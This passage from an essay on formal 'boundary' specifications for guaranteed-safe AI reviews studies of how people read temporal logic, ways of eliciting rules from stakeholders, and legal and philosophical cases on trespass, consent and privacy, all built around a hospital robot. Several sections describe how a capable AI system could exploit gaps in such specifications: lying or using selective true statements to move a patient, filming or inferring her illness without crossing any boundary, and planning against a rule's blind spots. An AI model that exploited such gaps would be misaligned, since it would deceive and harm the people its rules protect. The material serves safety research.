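| Household | An address, with disputed cases | Varies with law and custom | Legislatures and courts |

Authority is probably the easiest of these to supply. Committees chose thresholds of 4,000 feet and 0.49 joules without a theory of what a boundary is, and a hospital ethics board could choose a threshold too. But the board would need a quantity to set the threshold on, as would the collective deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues hope for.

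Identifying stakeholders is a problem mainly when they don't have bodies. A motion-tracking system that can follow a worker's hands can also follow a patient's, so rules about physical contact should extend to hospitals once somebody has tested suitable limits. The system can't identify a family, a town, or people who haven't been born.

Measurement is the hardest condition to meet. The pain limits come from a repeatable procedure in which testers press harder on a volunteer until the volunteer reports pain, then record the pressure. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for measuring whether a robot is herding a patient back to bed. The distance between her and the robot isn't enough to tell, because a robot standing half a metre in front of her might be blocking her way or offering her something to lean on. Asking her would help, but her answer would depend on why the robot was there, which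 its sensors can't measure.

The two physical systems also have the advantage of needing to look only a short time ahead. SARA shield has to predict a person's movements only until the robot can stop. A stopped robot counts as safe, but stopping would not be safe for an AI that had automated the whole economy.

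## Turning stakeholders' words into formal predicates

Committees that set rules for aircraft and robot arms can have specialists write and check a formula, but the patient in the corridor has only her own words, such as "do not come into my space without asking". Somebody has to translate those words into a predicate, and she has to be able to tell whether the translation is right, because only she knows what she meant.

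### How well people read and write temporal logic

Most experiments on this use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes trajectories with a few operators. G means "at every moment from now on", F "at some moment", X "at the next moment" and U "until". A first attempt at the patient's rule might be

G (in → asked)

or "at every moment, if the robot is in her space, it has asked".

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) grew out of a robotics talk in which the speaker made a mistake while explaining LTL and nobody in the audience pointed it out. The study surveyed three classes of logic students (90, 57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. The first class helped identify typical errors. The other two classes each got 47% of formulas wrong when translating from English into LTL, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Translating from LTL into English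 was easier. The students got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers 15%.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. Without it, the patient's rule is "in → asked", which LTL applies only to the first moment of the trip, when the robot is still at the pharmacy hatch. The rule then holds whatever the robot does later, and a verifier would prove it immediately.

People also misread U. In LTL, "The robot stays out of her space until it asks" requires the robot to ask at some point. A robot that delivers to another ward and never goes near her or asks would break the rule. About half of the class of 57 missed this requirement.

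A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, compared writing formulas with judging whether a given trajectory satisfies one. The table shows the share of wrong answers. The questions differed between groups, so the shares are best compared within each row.

| Group | Writing a formula | Explaining a formula | Judging a trajectory |
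|---|---|---|---|
| 24 researchers, mostly at a symposium on temporal logic | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| 22 students on an AI course, 2023 | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| 31 engineering students before any lecture on LTL | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| 24 engineering students after a lecture | 63% | 39% | 20% |

Part of the gap between judging and writing comes from the question format. Judging a trajectory is a yes-or-no question, so people who guess are right about half the time. If every wrong answer was a guess, there were about as many lucky guesses, and the share of questions people couldn't answer is roughly double their error rate. That would be 17% for the researchers, still only half their error rate in writing, and 54% for the beginners, not far below their 66% error rate in writing.

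A stakeholder who approves a specification has a harder task than either of these, because she has to decide whether every trajectory that satisfies it is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numbers and time limits. For each rule, participants had to say whether it was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed it would win. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

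Participants tended to approve rules, and they did worst on the dangerous ones, which allowed the robot to lose. They preferred having the formulas in English, but this didn't measurably improve their scores. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were just as confident when they were wrong.

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had some participants draw three winning trajectories that obeyed a rule before calling it valid, or one losing trajectory that did before calling it invalid. The 55 participants judged ten rules each and averaged 65%, against 50% for guessing. Those who drew examples and got feedback from software scored 67%, those who drew them without feedback 66%, and those who drew none 62%, but these differences were not significant. This is disappointing but not very surprising, since three winning trajectories are weak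 evidence that no losing one exists. Participants had to find the losing trajectory themselves, which software can do better.

### Well formed and correct

A translation can produce a formula that breaks the grammar of the logic, or a well-formed formula that doesn't express what the speaker meant. A parser can detect only the first kind of error.

In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models write formulas that are well formed and have the right meaning. On 36 deliberately hard sentences, 97.2% of the formulas from their best system were well formed, but only 50.0% had the meaning an expert had assigned to the sentence. When the system's stored examples included near-copies of some test sentences, these figures rose to 100% and 75%. Enforcing the grammar can widen the gap. On another set of 70 sentences, 95.7% of one model's formulas were well formed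 and 68.5% were correct when it worked without help. When the researchers put the grammar in its prompt and blocked any output that broke it, 97.1% were well formed but only 50.0% were correct.

These were small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which a hospital could run on its own computers. Today's leading models would probably make fewer mistakes, but some of the errors come from ambiguous sentences. When Andresel and colleagues also accepted other plausible readings, the score on the hard set rose from 50.0% to 63.9%. For example, "Every request is followed by a grant" doesn't specify whether the grant comes in the same step, in the next one or at any later time, so a stronger model could only make a better guess.

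The system resolved some of these ambiguities by copying the interpretation from stored translations of similar sentences. When the researchers changed the stored interpretation of "whenever a and b do not hold", the new translation changed too. If a hospital used such a system, whoever compiled the examples would be deciding how it interpreted many patients' statements.

Code contracts, which state what must be true of a program's inputs and outputs, have the same problem. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, reports that contracts written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a large collection of Java projects. But Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct, and that software can at most help to test it. Two properties matter:

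- Soundness: the specification accepts correct behaviour.
- Completeness: it rejects incorrect behaviour.

Testers evaluate a specification by checking that it accepts examples of correct behaviour, then corrupting the examples and counting how many it rejects. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a contract for a program that lists the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". The contract required every element in the result to be in both lists, but it didn't require every shared element to be in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed.

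The same test works for the patient's rule. If we delete the asking from a visit in which the robot asked first, the rule should reject the resulting trajectory. The version without G fails because it accepts every visit corrupted in this way. But the correct examples still have to come from the patient.

### Asking the stakeholder to judge examples

Developers can get a rule by asking people to state it or by learning it from examples of good and bad behaviour, as *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes. Several recent tools combine the two. They start with several candidate formulas and search for a trajectory that one candidate allows and another forbids. The stakeholder says whether that trajectory is acceptable, and her answer eliminates at least one candidate without her having to read a formula. Siu and colleagues had recommended something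 similar, offering people several rules to choose from, because people tend to approve a rule when it is the only one they are shown.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) automates the search by converting each candidate formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the trajectories the formula allows. It then combines these automata to find trajectories that only a given candidate accepts, and trajectories that the candidate rejects but at least one other accepts.

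For "do not come into my space without asking", a language model might propose four rules of the form G (in → p), which differ only in p:

- Asked once: the robot has asked at some time.
- Asked this visit: the robot has asked since it was last outside her space.
- Agreed: she has said yes for this visit.
- Still agrees: she has said yes for this visit and has not taken it back.

| Trajectory | Asked once | Asked this visit | Agreed | Still agrees | Her answer |
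|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot asks, she agrees, it visits and leaves. Later it returns without asking. | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | No need to ask |
| The robot asks, she doesn't reply, and it comes in. | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Not acceptable |
| The robot asks, she agrees, and it comes in. She tells it to leave and it stays. | Allows | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Not acceptable |

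The software begins with the visit where she doesn't reply, because it divides the four candidates evenly. Her answer removes the first two. The visit where she changes her mind then decides between the other two, so two questions are enough. Taken literally, her sentence only requires the robot to ask, and a faithful translator might have stopped at "asked this visit". (Whether her yes was valid consent is a separate matter.)

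In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) tried a method of this kind, called PICK, on people with almost no knowledge of LTL. With three to nine candidate formulas, participants had to classify a median of 8 to 13 trajectories. If the answers rule out every candidate, PICK reports a problem instead of choosing the least bad one. Lahiri describes a similar tool for programmers, TiCoder, which shows them inputs on which different versions of AI-written code give different results. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about the code rose from 40% to 84%. The effect was large, but the study was small and used short programs from benchmarks.

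Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, go further by considering every formula up to a certain size, as many as 5.1 million. They prove that their method finds the right rule if it is among these formulas and the method compares all the rival formulas. The method found the right rule every time in tests on 36 rules. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more answers, or 2.5 when a model of the environment ruled out impossible trajectories.

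Those answers came from a simulated stakeholder that never made a mistake. The method discards every formula that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the right rule. If the patient misjudged one trajectory in 20, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be about 44%.

A more basic limit is that the search shows her only trajectories on which the candidate rules disagree. If she collapses before the robot has ever asked her anything, all four rules forbid it to rush in and help without asking first. All four also allow it to park just outside her space and film her. She might object to both results, but the search would never show her either trajectory.

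Roy and Huang partly address this by testing the final rule on fresh random trajectories. The bound that applied to model error in the corridor applies here too. If the stakeholder judges 300 trajectories and agrees with the rule on all of them, then with 95% confidence the rule is wrong on at most 1% of such trajectories. To lower that limit to one in a million, she would have to judge about three million. The bound covers only trajectories drawn at random in the same way, whereas a capable planner may search for the ones the rule gets wrong.

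Even then, the terms used to describe the examples have to cover what matters to her. Roy and Huang fix the basic terms in advance, such as "pickup" and "deliver" for their delivery robot. If the only terms are "in" and "asked", a filmed visit and an unfilmed one can have identical descriptions. "In" also needs a definition of her space, perhaps from a neural predicate trained on separate examples.

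### When stakeholders disagree

Her space has no natural edge. On a shared ward, custom might put it at the curtain or at arm's length from the bed, and the man in the next bed might put it somewhere else. Several lines may be defensible, as with property and town boundaries. The commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* who raised those cases saw this as an advantage, because developers could program the boundaries that local law already protects instead of deriving new ones. That would make such systems easier to deploy, but it would leave out people whose claims rest on custom that the law doesn't recognise.

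Software can find some conflicts between rules. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. A checker found that no trajectory satisfies all three. When the researchers reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as "no request is ever made". The checker also exposed this mistranslation, which contradicted the third requirement.

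Without the third requirement, however, the first two are consistent, since both hold if nobody ever requests anything. A consistency check can miss real conflicts between stakeholders for the same reason. The patient wants no robot in her space unless she agrees, and the hospital wants emergency medicines at every bed within a minute. Both rules hold on any trip without an emergency, so they pass the check. It finds the conflict only if someone adds the case where she is unconscious. A verifier with a world model can run a better check by testing whether any controller could keep both rules in every situation the model allows.

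Pooling people's answers to examples doesn't resolve a conflict either. If two patients give opposite answers about the same trajectory, no formula fits both. If they answer about different trajectories, the software may find a formula that fits all the answers but expresses something neither patient wants.

The programme that Ammann directs has a strand on this called sociotechnical integration. It covers ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications, and quantitative methods, including bargaining solutions, for combining their preferences when these are only partly known. The goal is for specifications to come close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection. The call for proposals has closed, and by May 2026 the programme had committed all the money for its tooling work, which includes this strand. Ammann's description of the strand doesn't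 include any projects or results.

The best-known bargaining solution, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the option that maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose the robot must stop and ask at a distance of d metres from the patient, where d is between 0 and 2. The patient values this arrangement at 1 + d. A second patient, whose medicines arrive later the more often the robot stops, values it at 3 − d. If they can't agree, there is no robot and both get 0. The product (1 + d)(3 − d) is highest at d = 1, so this solution sets the boundary at one metre.

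Now suppose a nurse could bring the second patient's medicines, so that having no robot is worth 1 to him. His gain is then 2 − d, and the best distance falls to half a metre. The first patient loses half her space only because the second has a better alternative. This may be tolerable when setting the distance at which a robot asks, which custom leaves open anyway. But bargaining would be a poor way to decide how hard the robot may hit her, so a specification would have to fix the limits on bodily contact first and leave them out of the bargaining.

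## Where formal predicates and ideas of intrusion part ways

A limit on force protects the patient from a blow, but people don't judge intrusion by force or any other single quantity. The nurse's breath enters the patient's lungs all day without wronging her. A surgeon may cut her open if she agrees. A lie can ruin her without touching her, and a camera can expose her even though it only receives light. Philosophers, judges and psychologists have analyzed many such cases, and their conclusions are a good test of the formal definitions.

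### Breath, smoke and light

A rule against every boundary crossing would not allow anyone to be in a hospital, because everyone gives off heat, sheds skin and breathes out carbon dioxide. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked about the carbon dioxide in breath and about how much alcohol one person may give another, and could not think of one convincing rule for all such cases.

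The same problem arises in philosophical debates about self-ownership, the view that people have property rights over their own bodies. On this view, taking someone's kidney without permission is wrong because the kidney is hers. *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (Sobel, 2012) explains that the view is attractive because nobody has to work out how much she would suffer or how many other people the kidney would help. A boundary specification is attractive because it also avoids these calculations.

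Sobel then imagines a pollutant that comes from driving cars, flying planes, mowing lawns and making toasters. Its only effect is to make people itch once a year. It lands on their skin without permission, so it infringes their property rights. If the size of the harm makes no difference, each itch needs as strong a justification as taking a kidney, and much of the world's industry and transport has to stop. *Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016) uses the more ordinary example of car exhaust that settles in a neighbour's lungs, and argues that non-libertarians face the difficulty too.

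Railton argued in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985) that property rights of this kind, applied to pollution, would severely restrict the freedom that their defenders care about. He also thought they might be too weak against risk, because they may permit people to impose dangers that never turn into damage. Guaranteed-safe AI handles the second problem fairly well because its specifications limit the probability of contact, so a robot that speeds past a patient and happens to miss her can still fail the check. But the limit can't be zero, because then the robot could never leave the pharmacy. If a hospital group's robots make 10,000 trips a day, a limit of one in a million per trip still allows an average of nearly four collisions a year.

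Robert Nozick, a leading defender of strong property rights, saw that a ban on every small infringement would leave people with little freedom. On Sobel's reading, Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* addresses this with a rule of "cross and compensate", under which one person may cross another's boundary without asking if compensation leaves the other no worse off by her own standards. Trivial crossings would then require little compensation, and polluters could pay into a common fund instead of asking everyone's permission. The rule forbids crossings that no payment could make up for, such as killing someone.

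This would be a dangerous rule to give an AI system. It replaces the boundary with a price, and the price depends on the patient's preferences, which the world model would have to contain. Sobel notes that people may misstate their preferences or have unusual ones. A system with plenty of money could also pay to cross most boundaries short of killing. Nozick wanted to restrict the rule, partly because a practice of paid crossings would frighten even people whose boundaries nobody had crossed, but Sobel finds his reasons weak.

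In *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Sobel advises tying the strength of the protection to the seriousness of the harm. That suits a machine better, and standards for robot arms already do this by setting limits in joules. But it loses part of the appeal of self-ownership, because someone now has to measure the harm.

Judges have had to decide when a crossing is too small to matter in law. In *Martin et ux v. Reynolds Metals Co* (1959), the Supreme Court of Oregon considered an aluminium plant that released about 800 pounds of fluorides a day, as gases and as particles too small to see. Some settled on neighbouring land and made it unfit for cattle. Trespass interferes with someone's exclusive possession of land, while nuisance interferes with their use and enjoyment of it. The distinction mattered because the landowners could claim for six years of trespass but only two of nuisance.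 The company argued that the fluorides were at most a nuisance. The court ruled that they were a trespass, reasoning that an object's energy or force matters rather than its size, and upheld damages of $91,500.

A predicate that checked the size of each object crossing the fence would have allowed every particle, and so would have found no violation by the plant. The court still wanted a lower limit, and thought that a grain of sand, or candlelight on the screen of a drive-in cinema, would ordinarily be too trifling to count. But it gave no number, because the answer also depends on what the landholder is entitled to. In an earlier case, a drive-in cinema had lost its claim against a neighbour whose floodlights spoiled the picture. The court suggested that the cinema might have won if the neighbour had aimed the lights at the screen on purpose. It concluded that trespass "involves a weighing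 process". In *Ream v. Keen*, a later Oregon case, the judges applied the same line of decisions to smoke from a fire.

The kind of property matters too. A landowner can sue over a harmless intrusion, but the owner of a movable object generally has to show some injury. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel engineer had sent six mass e-mails criticising the company, each to thousands of employees. The Supreme Court of California found no trespass, because the messages neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their working. A boundary predicate that copied these rules would need a world model that records what kind of thing the boundary encloses.

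The best way to handle trivial crossings is therefore to set a harm threshold on each person's total exposure. Suppose a patient can safely breathe 100 units of a cleaning vapour a day, and a rule lets each robot release one unit near her. The rule keeps her safe with 50 robots, but with 200 she breathes twice the safe amount even though every robot complies. Checking what would have happened without any one robot doesn't help, because she would still have breathed 199 units. The world model has to add up her exposure from every source and include the relation between dose and injury. Someone then has to divide the permitted 100 units among the robots' owners.

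### Permission to cut

A surgeon's incision is far from trivial, and no measurement at the skin can distinguish it from a stabbing. Critch's test for such cases, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, is whether the crossing respects the decision rule of the system whose boundary is crossed. In his example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. This crosses Bailey's boundary but does not violate it if Bailey's decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up. By the same test, an operation is acceptable if the patient's own decision-making leads her to accept it.

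A verifier could check part of this by intervention. It would set the patient's answer to "no" in the world model and see whether the surgeon stops. If the operation goes ahead anyway, her "yes" wasn't what permitted it. The check has to use the answer she gave beforehand, because she makes no decisions under anaesthetic.

Consent is harder to handle when the patient gives it for a bad reason. Suppose the surgeon lies to her. The lie enters through her ears, her decision rule processes it normally, and she agrees. Because nothing has interfered with the rule, Critch's test, read literally, counts her agreement as permission. The test also counts agreement that the surgeon gets by threatening her, because a threat also enters through her ears.

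The usual legal principle is stricter and requires consent to be informed, competent and free. Fraud therefore invalidates it, and a doctor who operates after lying to a patient may have committed battery. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) asked whether ordinary people agree. In one of her scenarios, Marvin is considering an optional ankle operation and would refuse if he had to pay for it himself. His doctor knows that his insurance won't cover it but says that it will, and Marvin agrees. Sommers asked 97 American adults to rate how far he had consented, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 67, and 35% gave the maximum.

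Other deceptions produced similar results. The average was 73 when a researcher lied about the purpose of a study, and 82 when police lied about what they were searching for. It fell to 49 when a man lied about having HIV and infected his partner. Respondents did not excuse the liars. When a man falsely told a woman that he was unmarried so that she would sleep with him, they rated her consent at 77 and the wrongness of his behaviour at 85. They did think that threats and incapacity defeat consent, so their view differs from both Critch's test and the law:

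| How the patient came to say yes | Critch's test, read literally | Most of Sommers's respondents | Usual legal principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon told her the truth | Permitted | Consent | Consent |
| The surgeon lied about the cost | Permitted | Consent | No consent |
| The surgeon threatened her | Permitted | No consent | No consent |
| Someone injected her with a drug that clouded her judgement | Not permitted | No consent | No consent |

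Critch's test catches the drug because the injection changes her from the inside, so her own rule no longer produces the answer.

These results complicate any plan to learn a consent predicate from people's judgements. A network trained on such answers would tend to let a surgical robot lie to patients about the bill. Sommers found that lay judgements resemble an old legal distinction, under which lies about the nature of an act defeat consent but lies about side matters don't. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), she tried to predict the judgements from two linguistic tests of how people understand an action, and only one test predicted them. So people seem to have a rule, but it isn't obvious that a machine should adopt it. US research regulations, for example, require scientists who plan to deceive their subjects to apply for a waiver of consent.

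A stronger version of Critch's test would match the law on lies. The verifier replaces the false statement with the true one, runs the patient's decision rule again, and accepts her consent only if she still says yes, whereas Marvin would say no. But this requires an accurate model of how she decides, and a set of possible behaviours is not enough. If the set includes a patient who refuses when she hears the truth, as it almost always should, the verifier can never establish that her consent was valid.

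A more practical repair is to check the procedure. Before the cut, the surgeon must have told her each fact on a list, each statement must have been true, and she must have agreed afterwards and not changed her mind. The model then needs only a record of what people said and of the facts on the list, not her reasons. But somebody has to write the list, and they may leave out Marvin's insurance.

Ruling out threats requires another condition, that refusing must not leave the patient worse off than she is entitled to be. "Without this operation you will probably die" is a warning, but "Without this operation you will get no painkillers" is a threat, because she is entitled to painkillers whatever she decides. The model has to include those entitlements, as it does for the definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues.

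Dalrymple hoped for a more general approach. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* he said that Critch's full vision of boundary protocols, if it worked out, would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries. Chris Lakin, who was questioning him, described the idea roughly as finding the right protocol and following it so that cooperation with other agents is safe. The robot that may enter the patient's space only while she still agrees follows a small protocol of this kind. Engineers can write such rules one at a time, but a general theory would have to determine which sequences of asking, telling and agreeing make a crossing acceptable, and Dalrymple had no mathematics for that.

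### Lies and poisoned food

Poison in the patient's soup reaches her stomach the same way the soup does. If the model counts her mouth among her perceptions, infiltration is zero, because the state of her mouth already accounts for everything that happens next. Sommers describes nineteenth-century judgments that rejected this view and treated feeding someone poisoned chocolates as battery, just like forcing the poison down her throat. One court upheld a druggist's conviction for assault and battery after he put a powerful laxative in a customer's candy as a prank.

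The simplest way to handle poison is to check the patient's condition directly, as ARIA's predicate "Injured" does. The world model then has to include digestion, dose and allergies, since peanuts are safe for some patients and harmful to others. This works, but it replaces a rule about boundaries with a rule about health, which boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

Lies are a harder case, because courts don't usually treat a harmful message as a trespass on whatever carried it. In the Intel case, the company complained that its staff had lost working time reading and discussing the e-mails. The Supreme Court of California replied that this was no more an injury to the computers than an unpleasant letter is an injury to a mailbox. It pointed to other areas of law that cover the content of messages, such as defamation and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Earlier cases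 had treated bulk advertising e-mail as trespass because its volume overloaded the machines, not because of its content.

Some defenders of property rights do not count most lies as violations. Rothbard, in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, lists "mere lying" among the acts that people do not think should be punished by force, except where the liar breaks a contract to transfer property. This position is consistent, and it may be tolerable between people, who can argue back and warn each other, but it is much less tolerable as a rule for a capable AI system. A robot forbidden to push a patient out of a corridor could still get her to leave by falsely telling her that her daughter is waiting downstairs.

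A limit on how much a robot's words can change what a person does applies equally to lies and true warnings. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of leaving the ward in the next minute, and a 99% chance if the robot tells her there is a fire. The robot's influence on her is the same whether or not there is a fire, so a limit strict enough to stop the lie also stops the warning. To stop only the lie, the rule has to compare what the robot says with what is true.

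A rule against false statements would help, but a robot could still mislead her with true ones. "The last patient who refused this medicine died" may be true even if that patient died in a car accident. To prevent this, the rule would have to forbid the robot from saying anything that makes her beliefs less accurate. The world model would then have to represent her beliefs, but it may have no variable for them, just as it may have none for her decisions. Even this rule wouldn't be enough, because the robot could keep her beliefs accurate while mentioning only the facts that favour its plan.

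A hospital could instead restrict the robot to a list of approved sentences, each with a condition attached. The robot could say "I have your medicine" only when its compartment holds medicine with the patient's name on it. A checker can verify that the robot never says a listed sentence when its condition is false, and the model has to include only the facts that the conditions mention. People would still have to look for misleading combinations of true sentences. That is feasible for 50 sentences, but not for an assistant that talks freely, which is the kind of AI most people now use.

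### Watching without entering

If the robot stops outside the patient's curtain and films her through a gap without her knowing it is there, infiltration is zero because nothing enters her. Exfiltration also misses the intrusion, because it measures how much she reveals, and the wrong lies in what someone does to collect that information. Her visible movements belong to her active boundary, so the model counts what they reveal as a proper output. A heat camera might pick up warmth that the model treats as a leak from her interior, but exfiltration has the same value whether or not anyone points a camera at her, because her body gives off the heat anyway.

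A robot can intrude by inference even when it observes nothing private. Suppose 2% of the patients on a ward have a certain illness. Of those who have it, 90% get up more than six times a night, compared with 5% of the others. The robot notices that one patient gets up this often, which raises the probability that she is ill from 2% to 27%. It then delivers her a medicine that people with the illness are 20 times as likely to need, which raises the probability to 88%. From what anybody in the corridor could see, the robot has learned that she is probably ill, which she may not have told her family.

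The best-developed repair comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as a right to appropriate flows of personal information rather than secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms under which it is shared. A patient may share her diagnosis with her doctor, but the doctor may not pass it to her employer. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expressed part of this theory in temporal logic.

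Datta, Blocki and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, describe how the approach grew to cover all the privacy requirements in two American laws, HIPAA for health information and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for finance. The rules come in two kinds. A positive norm permits a disclosure if some condition holds, such as that its purpose is treatment. A negative norm forbids a disclosure unless some condition holds, such as that the patient has authorised the release of her psychotherapy notes. In simplified form, the whole policy is

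G [ s sends r information of type t about q → (at least one positive norm holds) and (every applicable negative norm holds) ]

where G means "at every moment", as before. If the delivery robot tells the nurse that the patient has an infection, the norm for treatment permits it. If it sends the same fact to the manufacturer of the cleaning robot, no positive norm may apply, and the disclosure is a violation. This predicate is close to what a boundary specification needs. It distinguishes a crossing from a violation, and it can refer to earlier events such as a customer's chance to opt out. It can also create later duties. If a patient is in a coma when the hospital lists her in its directory, staff must offer her the chance to opt out once this becomes practicable.

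The world model has to record everyone's role, and roles change, as when the nurse becomes a patient. It also needs the type of each piece of information. Software can often supply both. But the laws also refer to purposes and beliefs. A hospital may tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime, and no log entry shows whether it actually suspected one.

Datta and colleagues therefore automate only part of the checking. Their program marks each basic statement as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and returns the rest to be checked later. In tests on simulated logs, it handled the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule. Human auditors have to settle questions of purpose and belief, and a second program learns from experience where they should look and how often. This arrangement suits a hospital, which can discipline someone after the fact. A verifier for guaranteed-safe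 AI has to finish before the system acts, so it would have to treat every unknown purpose as improper or trust someone's label for it.

The norms also apply mainly when someone passes information on, and the robot that worked out the patient's illness has told nobody. The logic can also express rules about how an organisation uses information, but those rules often depend on what the information is used for. It may be easier to limit what the robot remembers. If it has to erase where it saw people at the end of each trip, it can't count how often the patient gets up at night, and the medicine alone raises the probability of illness to only 29%. A checker could enforce this by comparing two runs that differ only in the patient's movements and requiring the robot's memory to be the same after both trips. The drawback is that the robot would never learn that she walks slowly.

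Formalising the norms doesn't show that they are good. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* reports that the researchers formalised only the descriptive part of Nissenbaum's theory. The theory also offers a method for working out which norms a setting ought to have, but that question still has to be settled by argument.

### Do the repairs bring the value judgements back?

Boundaries were meant to spare people from writing down everything they value, but every repair above adds a judgement about values. Somebody has to decide what dose is safe, what a surgeon must disclose, which painkillers a patient may expect and who may see her diagnosis. Sobel makes a similar point about self-ownership. Its defenders could protect people's liberties without weighing how much each infringement mattered, but their simple argument no longer works once they start weighing.

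A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* treats boundaries as a tool for coordination, useful in some situations and harmful in others. Two people locked in a small closet, for example, can't insist on personal space. On this view, people should ask which boundaries would work well given their situation and goals, so the choice of boundaries depends on their values. If that is right, a formula for information flow can't determine which boundaries a machine should respect.

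The opposite answer is that the repairs bring back only some values, and in a manageable form. Datta and colleagues could formalise HIPAA without deciding what makes a life go well, because legislators and regulators had already settled who may share health information with whom. A rule that the surgeon must ask for consent contains none of the patient's values, because it leaves the decision to her, and she may refuse for reasons that nobody else understands. Institutions already have such rules. Critch cites the Belmont Report, an American code of ethics for research on human subjects, which makes respect for autonomy a principle.

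This second answer is convincing for bodily contact, surgery and medical records, where the missing judgements are specific and often already in writing. Dalrymple asked only for a specification much smaller than the whole of ethics, not for one free of values. The answer is far less convincing for manipulation, because the rule there depends on what the patient would believe and choose if the system treated her honestly, and no committee can supply that in a table of limits. A capable system could also exploit this gap most easily, because it only has to talk to her.
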